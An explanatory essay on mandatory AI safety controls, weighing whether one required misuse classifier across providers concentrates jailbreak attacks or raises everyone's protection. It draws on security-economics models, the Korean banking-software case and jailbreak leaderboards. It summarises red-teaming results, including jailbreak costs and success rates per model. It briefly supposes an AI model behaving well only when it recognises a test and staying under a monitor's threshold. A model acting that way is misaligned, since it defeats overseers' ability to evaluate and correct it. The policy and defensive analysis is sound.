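# Mandatory AI safety controls and the adversaries that adapt to them

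## The question and the concepts it needs

A mandatory AI safety control is a safeguard that a law, government order or binding standard requires many developers or providers of AI systems to use. It may be a filter on what people ask a chatbot, a test that a model must pass before release, or a system that watches for misuse afterwards. Emissions testing, banking and card payments have similar rules. The dispute is over a side effect of everyone relying on the same safeguard. An attack that breaks it in one system may also work in all the others, which could attract more attacks and make many systems fail together.

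Suppose a regulator requires every company offering a large AI model to run the same misuse classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests and answers as allowed or harmful. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the system to give help its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak that evades the shared classifier may work on every company's model, rather than just one as before the rule, unless something else in a particular model stops it. Months of work on that one classifier can therefore be worthwhile where they were not before. However, an attacker whom one provider refuses can no longer count on finding a laxer classifier at another.

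When a regulator requires every provider to run the same classifier, each provider saves the cost of designing its own and, if something goes wrong, can point out that it ran what the regulator prescribed. But the provider has less reason to look for a better classifier and less freedom to replace this one when its engineers find a vulnerability. It also has to accept the classifier's false refusals, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The regulator has only one classifier to inspect and repair, but it has to answer for the harmful requests that the classifier misses at every provider.

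Something close to this exists, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's laboratories. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for other developers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in tests and flagged no harmless ones. If every provider ran an exact copy, the same 5.2% of harmful queries would get through everywhere. The real miss rate could well be higher, because the test used synthetic prompts and a real attacker would look for queries that the classifier misses. However, two companies that follow the same blueprint may still build classifiers that make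 different errors.

### How a control comes to be everywhere

A control can spread by law, by government order, through a voluntary standard or because people like it. People who warn about the danger of every provider using the same control often confuse these routes. A law binds every provider, attackers can read it, and changing it takes a new rule.

A government order can work faster and more narrowly. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on an improved classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the controls ended on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce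 Secretary described those two weeks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The new classifier looks very much like a condition of returning to the market. But the order covered only one company's models, so it created no control that competitors shared.

Voluntary standards are harder to classify because they can become obligations with little change to their text. The presidential order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers engage with the government before wider release, and it imposed no licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the export controls later that month turned this framework into de facto licensing. Anthropic wants a shared voluntary standard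 for security and evaluation, and wants regulation to codify the resulting rules and apply them equally to all the leading developers.

Applications can come to rely on the same few models because those models are popular, without a regulator or anyone else deciding that they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a small number of general-purpose models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so that a fault in one model can reach every application built on it.

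A "required control" is a safeguard that law, government order or a binding standard imposes on many parties, while a "common control" is merely widespread. Attackers care about how many systems run a control and how long it will stay the same, not about its legal status as such. Legal requirements can increase both, so evidence about popular software is relevant to required controls but not conclusive.

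### What a rule may require, and who gains by defeating it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)

A proposal for outside inspection of AI companies defines a safeguard as a technical measure or process meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Measures that detect harm also count as safeguards, and a rule can require at least three kinds of them.

A classifier operates while the model is in use, and its designers must decide how many harmless requests to let it block. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company widened this safety margin for Fable 5, and the classifier it added in June flags still more routine coding and debugging. An evaluation tests the model, usually before release, and prevents harm only if somebody acts on the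 result. A monitoring layer checks a system in operation, for instance by searching past conversations for patterns of misuse, and raises an alarm or cuts off access.

An adversary is anyone who gains by defeating a control. The most familiar is the outside misuser, who mostly tries to get past classifiers and monitors. The regulated company can also be an adversary, because it gains if its model passes a required evaluation without the company paying to make it safe, or if it runs a required classifier at a setting so lenient that customers never notice it. The third is the AI model itself, if it has aims that its developers did not intend. Such a model would gain by behaving well whenever it recognised a test, and by keeping its conduct below a monitor's threshold. A test that everyone must use may be easier to recognise, because descriptions of it can end up in later models' training data.

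All three can respond to a control in two ways. Specialization means putting their effort into defeating that particular control. Displacement means leaving it intact and moving to a target, provider or country that it does not cover. When the move exploits a difference between rules, it is usually called regulatory arbitrage. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research group FAR.AI, found that some companies' defences were hardened while others were open to quick and cheap jailbreaks, so a terrorist refused by one model could look for another that would help. The alternative may even come from the same provider. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, including Claude Opus 4.8, the model to which it now sends the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks.

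### Monoculture

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. The word comes from farming, and the standard example is the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when a single rot destroyed genetically identical plants. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) brought the idea into public debate in computing. The report, which security specialists wrote for a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk because one exploit could work on nearly every machine.

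Schneier, one of the seven, later qualified the analogy in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the virulent Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. AI providers that share a classifier likewise differ in the models they train behind it.

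In 2007 the US Air Force was moving to require that all new desktop computers run virtually the same operating system and applications, which would create a software monoculture, and it asked a group of experts about the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) reports their answer. The experts distinguished attacks on badly configured machines, attacks on programming errors in the software, and attacks that abuse trust between machines. They predicted that a single configuration, locked down by experts, would remove many of the openings for the first kind. As a direct effect, attackers would specialize in errors in the shared software, where a monoculture is most exposed. The experts still advised the Air Force to proceed, and to add artificial diversity by randomizing how each machine lays out its memory. They gave this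 advice because they believed configuration errors were the main weakness at the time, but they had no data to check that belief.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attacker or an unexpected shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own evaluators, who are less accurate but err independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second relies on the same ranking, with the same mistakes, instead of a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

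In the proof, let U_A and U_H be the expected value of the hire for a firm that goes first with the algorithm or with its evaluators. For the firm that goes second, let U_AH be the value when its rival used the algorithm and it uses evaluators, and define U_AA and U_HH in the same way. Against a rival with the algorithm, a firm compares U_A + U_AA with U_H + U_AH. For some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators, these sums are equal. The firms' combined value when both use the algorithm is then U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH. If both used evaluators, it would be U_H + U_HH, which is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates. If the algorithm is made very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but together they are still worse off than if both used their own evaluators.

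The result depends on conditions about the rankings, chiefly that a second independent opinion is worth having, and it shows that a loss is possible but not how large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, in a more general version, the best achievable total is at most twice what self-interested firms reach. This limit assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and without some such assumption the loss has no bound. That assumption fits safeguards poorly, because an attacker searches for the inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

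Raghavan has since become less worried, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. To the complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts people out of every job, they reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. They grant that if every firm instead hires anyone above a fixed score, an applicant has better chances when the firms' algorithms differ. A misuser is in that applicant's position, because no quota limits how many harmful requests get through and one acceptance is enough. Applied to safeguards, the hiring literature therefore gives some support for sharing a control as well as a warning against it.

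None of this work is about mandates. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), which models financial markets where traders use similar AI, comes closer. Under the label "The Regulatory Paradox", it says that if all institutions must use the same risk models or meet the same stress-test criteria, their strategies converge further. This claim follows from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real markets.

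### More attacks and larger failures

Monoculture can do two kinds of harm. Attackers may attack more often or try harder because they gain more from each success. Failures may also coincide, which makes the worst case worse even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Suppose ten providers each have their own control, and each control has an independent 10% chance of falling to an attacker within a year. On average, one provider fails a year, and the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If the providers instead share a single control with the same 10% chance of falling, the average is still one failure a year, but all ten fail together in about one year out of ten and none fail in the other years. This is the harm of coincidence, which occurs even without extra attackers. If the chance to defeat all ten at once then attracts enough effort to raise the probability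 to 20%, the average doubles to two failures a year, which is the harm of more attacks.

The same numbers can also be used to argue for sharing a control. With ten different controls, the chance that at least one fails during the year is about 65%, and a misuser who needs only one willing model will find it. With a shared control, the chance of failure is 10%. By this measure, the shared control is safer until concentrated attack pushes its chance of failure above 65%. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on whether the harm comes from one successful misuse or from many at once.

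In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues measure how well AI models resist attack individually and as a group. Their group measure is the smallest number of distinct attacks that will compromise a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. When they trained ten small language models on the outputs of one larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the group's resistance to having 85% of its models compromised fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%. In an experiment with simple classifiers of handwritten digits, the number of attacks needed dropped with no noticeable change in how often attacks on individual classifiers succeeded. These results show that testing each system alone can miss a growing common weakness, although the attackers could see inside the models, which users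 of a commercial service cannot, and the experiments tested models rather than required safeguards.

A remedy may reduce one harm without reducing the other. Prosecuting attackers makes attacks less attractive, but the shared flaw remains just as widespread. Releasing classifier updates to a few providers at a time limits the damage from a faulty update but does little to discourage attacks on the version that eventually runs everywhere.

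Differences between providers, which let a misuser choose the one with the weakest controls, are also distinct from layering, or defence in depth, which places several controls around one system so that an attack must pass them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that a single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01, whereas ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of 0.0000000001, provided that they fail independently. The benefit depends almost entirely on that independence. Shared failure, in which two or more controls fail on the same input or from the same cause, can bring the risk most of the way back to that of a single layer. A rule could cause shared failure by prescribing the same layers to everyone, or several layers that all come from one design.

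### Three positions

Those who favour diversity want providers to use different controls, so that an attack that breaks one doesn't work against everyone, though this takes more money and coordination. Those who favour a common control want everyone to share one good safeguard and spend the savings on guarding it, following the advice Schneier borrows from Mark Twain to put all your eggs in one basket and watch that basket. Others want the regulator to require a result, such as a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that get through), and let each provider choose how to achieve it.

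## The case that one required control concentrates attacks

People who want AI providers to keep different safeguards argue mainly from the time and money an attack takes. An attacker spends most of both before the first success, and then needs very little of either to use the same method on another target with the same safeguard.

The South Korean government made security software compulsory for online banking. Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, called the policy "a lesson in how not to regulate security". Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, wrote that the software's presence on most of the country's PCs makes it "a prime target".

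### The attacker's sum

Let C be the cost of developing a bypass once, p the chance that it works on a given target, v the attacker's gain from each success, and N the number of targets behind the same control. The expected gain is pvN, so the bypass is worth developing if

pvN > C

Suppose that C is $100,000, p is 0.5 and v is $10. With 10,000 targets, the expected gain is $50,000, so the attacker would lose money. With 100,000 targets, it is $500,000, five times the cost of the attack. The break-even point is 20,000 targets. The attack becomes profitable because more people use the control, even though the control is no weaker and the attacker no more skilled. If the same 100,000 targets were split evenly among ten controls that each cost $100,000 to break, none would be worth attacking. A shared control would also not be worth attacking if sharing let defenders build one that costs more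 than $500,000 to break.

The inequality leaves out the cost of attacking each additional target. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes scalable attacks, such as phishing, where doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost, from attacks whose cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Only a minority of attack types are scalable. If each target takes extra work costing c, the condition becomes (pv − c)N > C. In the example pv is $5, so an attack that needs more than $5 of work per target loses money, however widespread the control is. A jailbreak is scalable if anyone can copy and paste it, but not if an expert must rework it for every model and every request.

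The sum also assumes that gains add up across targets, which is true for someone who sells a jailbreak to many customers or runs a fraud through thousands of accounts, but not for a terrorist who needs only one success. A uniform control can still concentrate effort in the terrorist's case, because attackers who can no longer turn to a laxer provider all have to work on the same classifier, and any of them may publish a method the others can use.

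### Why many weaknesses are never attacked

When Florêncio and Herley published *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* in 2011, about two billion people used the Internet and most of them ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley explain the low rate by arguing that a criminal who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on all of them together, including those on whom the attack fails.

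"Where Do All the Attacks Go?" gives the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If 100 criminals try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. Each criminal's average return per person attacked is then a hundred-millionth of what the attack would seem to yield from one careless customer.

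One of their section headings reads "Diversity Is More Important than Strength". They argue that everyone can be careless as long as people are careless in different ways, because then no single kind of carelessness is common enough to be worth exploiting. This is probably the best theoretical argument against requiring one control. Ten providers that each use a different mediocre safeguard may get some protection because each flaw is rare, but they lose it when they all adopt the same mediocre safeguard.

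The argument fits AI misuse less well than bank fraud. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want something other than money or who target one particular victim, which leaves out terrorists and many state hackers. They also focus on assets, such as the money in a bank account, that are gone once one thief takes them. Each attacker earns less from such assets when there are more attackers, but any number of people can use the same instructions for making a weapon. A different limit on mass attacks may apply to AI. Herley points out that an attack reaching millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

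### The work-averse attacker

If the cost of developing an attack matters as much as the inequality implies, attackers should be slow to replace one that still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested this on attacks against ordinary computers. They assume that attackers won't pay to build a new exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, while the old one brings in enough. Of the N machines in the population, the old exploit can reach a fraction θ at the start, and this number shrinks over time as Nθe^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which owners patch. The best time to bring in a new exploit is

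T* = (1/δ) log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) Δθ N]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue from each machine, δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ the additional fraction of machines that the new exploit would open up beyond those the old one could reach. The attacker waits longer if C is higher and less time if Δθ is larger. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up no new machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to exploit it.

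In July 2013, Allodi and colleagues extracted data from the security company Symantec, whose products had recorded attacks on more than one million computers, each followed for up to three years. They built about 2.3 million observations, each of which pairs two successive attacks on similar machines and records the vulnerabilities targeted and the days between the attacks. When the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the second was more likely to target the same vulnerability than a new one. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier analysis of Symantec's records, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit is used for two years before another replaces it.

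The model also predicts that attackers will rarely build a second exploit for a software version they can already break into. This held for browser plugins, while the results for server software were mixed. The apparent exception in Internet Explorer came entirely from one pair of vulnerabilities. The published exploit for one was essentially the code for the other with the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work to make. This supports the idea that development effort drives the attackers' choice.

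These results are good evidence that mass attackers avoid fixed costs, as the case against a single control assumes. They are weaker evidence for the case's conclusion, because the study doesn't compare uniform populations with mixed ones. In the model, when many systems share a flaw, attackers have a reason to keep using their existing exploit and put off writing the next. A control that everyone shares might therefore face fewer distinct attacks, each reaching more systems, and blocking the one exploit in circulation would remove most of the danger from mass attackers. Allodi and colleagues do suggest running different software versions on different systems, so that each exploit reaches fewer machines. They also concede that other explanations fit the data, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers for the parts of an attack.

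The data are also old. In 2013 people had to find software vulnerabilities largely without AI models, which can now do some of that work, as the Fable 5 case showed. If C in the earlier example fell from $100,000 to $10,000, the break-even point would fall from 20,000 targets to 2,000, and all ten separate controls, with 10,000 targets each, would be worth attacking. Using different controls protects less when attacks are cheaper, which weakens the case for diversity.

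### When a minority platform becomes worth attacking

Apple's Macs were for years the usual example of safety through rarity. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would turn to them. The model assumes that Windows users run antivirus software which catches 80% of new malware, that Mac users run none, and that every computer is worth the same amount v to an attacker. If f is the market share of computers other than Macs, then according to the account carried by MacSurfer, a news site for Mac users, attacks on Macs start to pay when

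(1 − 0.8)fv = (1 − f)v

The value v cancels, which leaves f = 1/1.2, or about 83%. Macs become attractive at a share of roughly 17%, which Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* gives as "around 16 percent". If antivirus software stops a fraction d of attacks on the majority platform, the threshold for the minority is (1 − d)/(2 − d). Without any antivirus software it would be 50%, so the low threshold comes from the assumption that the minority has no defence, not from market share alone.

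Mass attacks on Macs, such as the Flashback trojan, came when Apple's share was only 11%. O'Donnell explained that he might have underestimated how well antivirus software protected Windows, according to *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, a post by Sparrowvsrevolution on the website Slashdot. A threshold of 11% requires a detection rate of about 88%. But Kim and colleagues cited rates of 5% to 46% for leading antivirus products against malware that had just appeared, which would put the threshold between 35% and 49%. The forecast got the direction right, but the Mac attacks hardly test the model because the threshold depends so heavily on the detection rate, which is uncertain.

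The main objection to this evidence is that market share, the value of the targets and the ease of attacking them tend to rise together. A widely used system may also have richer users, older code or more criminals who know it well, so it may suffer more attacks for reasons other than uniformity. Gruber (2008), who writes about Apple, pointed out that Macs had around 5% of the market but almost no malware, and thought a big part of the reason was how much unwanted software users were willing to tolerate. O'Donnell's model can also account for the near absence of malware, since attackers who pick the more profitable platform will leave the other alone until it crosses the threshold. The Mac figures fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

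Some evidence suggests that stronger security doesn't fully explain why Macs were attacked less. A security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* saw no big difference in security between Windows 7 and Apple's OS X, and attributed the low number of Mac attacks to the lack of a market for Mac attack tools. In SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story*, Charlie Miller, a specialist in Apple security, called the Mac "safer, but less secure" and compared it to a farmhouse in the country with no locks.

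These comments help rule out one rival explanation but introduce another. Criminals had spent twenty years building a trade in Windows exploits, according to SecurityWeek, and that trade made each new attack on Windows cheaper. So C depended on N, because Windows' long popularity had lowered C. A newly required AI classifier would not face such a market on its first day, though one could develop if the classifier stayed in place for years.

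### What a mandate adds to popularity

Part of this objection doesn't apply to a mandate, which can raise the number of targets behind a control without making any of them richer or more careless. An increase in attacks after a mandate would therefore be better evidence about uniformity than a comparison of Windows with Macs. A mandate also changes attackers' incentives in ways that popularity doesn't.

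A popular product can lose its users before an attacker has recovered the cost of a bypass, but if the law requires the product, the attacker can count on those users still being there next year. Allodi and colleagues' model allows a rough estimate of what this is worth. An attacker who keeps using an exploit until patching has made it useless earns a total of rNθ/(λ + δ), where λ is the rate of replacement and δ is the discount rate. Replacement slows down if changing the control means changing the rule. With a discount rate of 0.1 a year, cutting the rate of replacement from 0.9 to 0.1 a year makes the exploit five times as valuable, even if the number of targets stays the same.

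A mandate also makes vulnerable targets easier to find. Herley calculates that if an attacker's clues identify profitable targets correctly 90% of the time when one person in 100 is profitable, the same clues are right only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is. Anyone attacking a control that all banks or all AI companies must use can skip most of this search, because the rule shows who uses it.

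A required control is also easier for attackers to get and practise against in private, because regulators often have to publish what they require and companies need copies of the control to test their own systems. Criminals already do this with common products. Kim and colleagues describe malware firms that seem to have their own test departments, which check before releasing a new program that the main antivirus products don't detect it.

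South Korea shows most of these effects, although secrecy did not protect it. The government launched a banking system based on its own digital certificates in 1999, when American export restrictions had left foreign browsers with weak encryption. Banks supplied the missing functions through plugins for Internet Explorer, and later required customers to install antivirus software, a firewall and a program that encrypts keystrokes. The protocols for setting up session keys were never published, but two Chinese hackers still recorded customers' passwords and stole 450 million won, about $386,000, from 86 online accounts. Since every customer had to install the programs, anyone could take them apart. Yun and colleagues did so and found 19 vulnerabilities in seven products, including one that let a malicious website record keystrokes through the program meant to prevent it. One supplier had also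 left a test page open to the public, which an attacker could use to decrypt data its program had collected.

After the government moved to drop the old rules behind the requirement, banks and their suppliers kept the familiar design, and 11 of the 17 leading banks still made customers install the software before they could log in. In a survey of 400 people chosen to match the country's Internet users, 97% of those who banked online had installed it. Updates were slow because a supplier often could not remove a dangerous function without breaking the banks' websites. Yun and colleagues found an insurance company distributing a February 2019 version of one product while a public service distributed an August 2023 version. They also checked the computers of 48 volunteers, most of them in their twenties, and found versions from 2022 or earlier on 27 of them.

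North Korean hackers took advantage of this. Yun and colleagues put the damage in 2023 at 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers. The second number is probably too high. According to Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking* (2023), South Korea's intelligence service estimated that more than 10 million PCs had one of the breached programs installed, not that the hackers had got into that many.

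Even so, the Korean case doesn't show how much of the harm came from uniformity. North Korea would attack South Korean computers whatever software they ran. The programs were also badly designed, since they gave web pages powers that browsers deliberately withhold, and a program with such flaws would have been dangerous even if only one bank had used it. The researchers blame both the mandate and the design. They urge the country to replace non-standard, government-mandated software with web standards, according to *In South Korea, mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor*, a statement from KAIST, the university where several of them work. Most banks would then still rely on a common control, but one that many outside experts examine and that browser makers can update.

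There are few other cases to compare. In 2009 China withdrew its order to install the Green Dam filtering program after researchers found security flaws in it, and in 2019 technology companies opposed Kazakhstan's attempt to make citizens install a government certificate. In their conference slides, Yun and colleagues describe Korea as the exception because nobody withdrew or blocked its scheme. Unlike the Korean programs, an AI classifier can run on the provider's servers, where users can't take it apart or keep an old version. A regulator that let providers update it without prior approval would therefore avoid much of the delay seen in Korea. Attackers could still practise by sending it requests, and if all providers ran the same classifier, they could do so through the provider that monitored its customers least.

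## The case for a common required control

People who favour a common requirement expect that, without one, some providers would build good safeguards and others would build poor ones or none, and that attackers would go to the providers with poor safeguards or none. The argument that a shared control concentrates attacks depends on providers otherwise running different safeguards of similar quality, which these supporters doubt would happen.

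### The weakest provider

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research group that compared companies' safeguards in July 2026, argues that everyone's safety depends largely on the advanced model with the weakest safeguards, because attackers can choose among the models available to them. Schneier made a similar point about computer networks, saying that a network's security depends mainly on its least secure part.

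If breaking the safeguards of n providers costs C₁, C₂, … Cₙ, an attacker who needs only one willing model pays

min(C₁, C₂, … Cₙ)

This minimum rises only when the worst-protected model gets stronger safeguards. Market competition may not push its provider to add them, because the provider bears only a small part of the harm.

Some providers' safeguards are very weak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers could bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of tests in every domain. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. However, anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and run it without a classifier, and a rule for companies that offer models online would not prevent this.

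More capable models are not necessarily safer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. The testers broke every system, but the time they needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributed to investment in engineering.

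### What FAR.AI tested

The *AI Security Leaderboard* is the main evidence for the weakest-provider argument. FAR.AI tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

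The researchers tried these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

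| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, but random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Ten of the expert's combinations worked in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. A provider can therefore be weak in one domain and fairly strong in another, and a rule that covered only biology would have missed most of what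 FAR.AI found.

### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. With its default settings, the formula is

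cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and a share s of the combinations do well enough to be tried on another 95. The average chance that a combination passes both stages is w. R is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises as they become more alike, because many copies of one idea are harder to find than the same number of separate ideas. For example, if an attempt costs five cents, s is 10%, w is 2% and R is 2, the attacker pays about $88.

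With this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skips the first stage pays several times more, but the models rank in the same order by cost.

When no combination works, w is zero and the formula gives no finite cost. For those cases, FAR.AI used the statistical rule of thumb that if 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true share that work is probably below three in 1,000. FAR.AI therefore gives a minimum cost of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. This figure reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard, and the real cost could be much higher.

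All these costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because the automated grader that judged the answers missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of 600 answers that people also checked. But nobody checked whether the models' harmful answers were correct. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment because some jailbreaks are more severe than others.

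A bypass pays for the attacker if pvN exceeds C, and the gap in costs is large enough to affect that comparison. Suppose all four companies had equally many users and adopted a safeguard as strong as Claude Fable 5's, and one jailbreak worked on all of them. Compared with attacking Grok alone, N would rise fourfold, but C would rise about 245-fold, from $58 to more than $14,200. Attacking the shared control would be a worse investment even though it covers more targets. This is probably the best reply to the argument from concentration, but it assumes that the regulator picks a strong control. If every company adopted a safeguard as weak as Grok 4.5's, an attacker could break all of them for $58.

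### Newer models

All four companies have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, held a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.3% success rate would still have an even chance of breaking the model within about 230 attempts, unless the provider closed the account first.

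The gap between leading companies may have narrowed. In Gray Swan's own tests of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attempt broke OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's costs, but they differ by about a factor of two rather than a hundred.

SpaceXAI seems to have improved too. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 on its security index, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The newer Grok 4.7 High scores 93.31 and ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. If the index is accurate, a company with weak safeguards can catch up within months without a common required control. Publishing the results of a shared test might be enough to make some companies improve, although neither F5 Labs nor FAR.AI has shown that publicity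 caused the change.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets a model to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a model and uses the results to improve the attack. FAR.AI says these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, but running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much.

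FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because failing it is more informative than passing it. A model that fails has a weakness that other companies have already fixed with publicly described defences, while one that passes has only withstood a sample of known attacks. Two days before FAR.AI announced its leaderboard, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. Cisco's tests concerned biological weapons, the domain in which FAR.AI's random search had found no universal jailbreak.

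FAR.AI also recommends layering several safeguards. It suggests monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. It advises against relying on text filters alone, because attackers can often get around them.

The Minimal Standard is a common test, and FAR.AI proposes that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Companies can meet it with different safeguards, so the leaderboard gives more support to requiring a minimum level of protection from every provider than to requiring every provider to run the same classifier. Anyone arguing for a shared classifier also has to show that it brings benefits a common test would not.

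### What providers gain by sharing

The main benefit is that providers can pool money and expertise. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Schneier argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators. Suppose ten companies would each spend $2 million on their own classifier. If they instead spent $10 million together on a shared one, they would halve their total spending, and the classifier would still get five times the budget of each separate one.

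Small companies would gain most, since few can spend a year improving their own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers choose different combinations of safeguards based partly on their resources, and that classifiers may also be useful to companies that build products on other developers' models. With a shared classifier, these companies could start with protection they could not have built.

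However, some of the best safeguards may be hard to share. FAR.AI considers monitors of a model's internal activity harder to bypass, in many cases, than filters that only read text. Each model's internal activity is different, so every provider would need to train its own monitor. If a small company received only the text filter, it would have a safeguard that FAR.AI advises against using alone.

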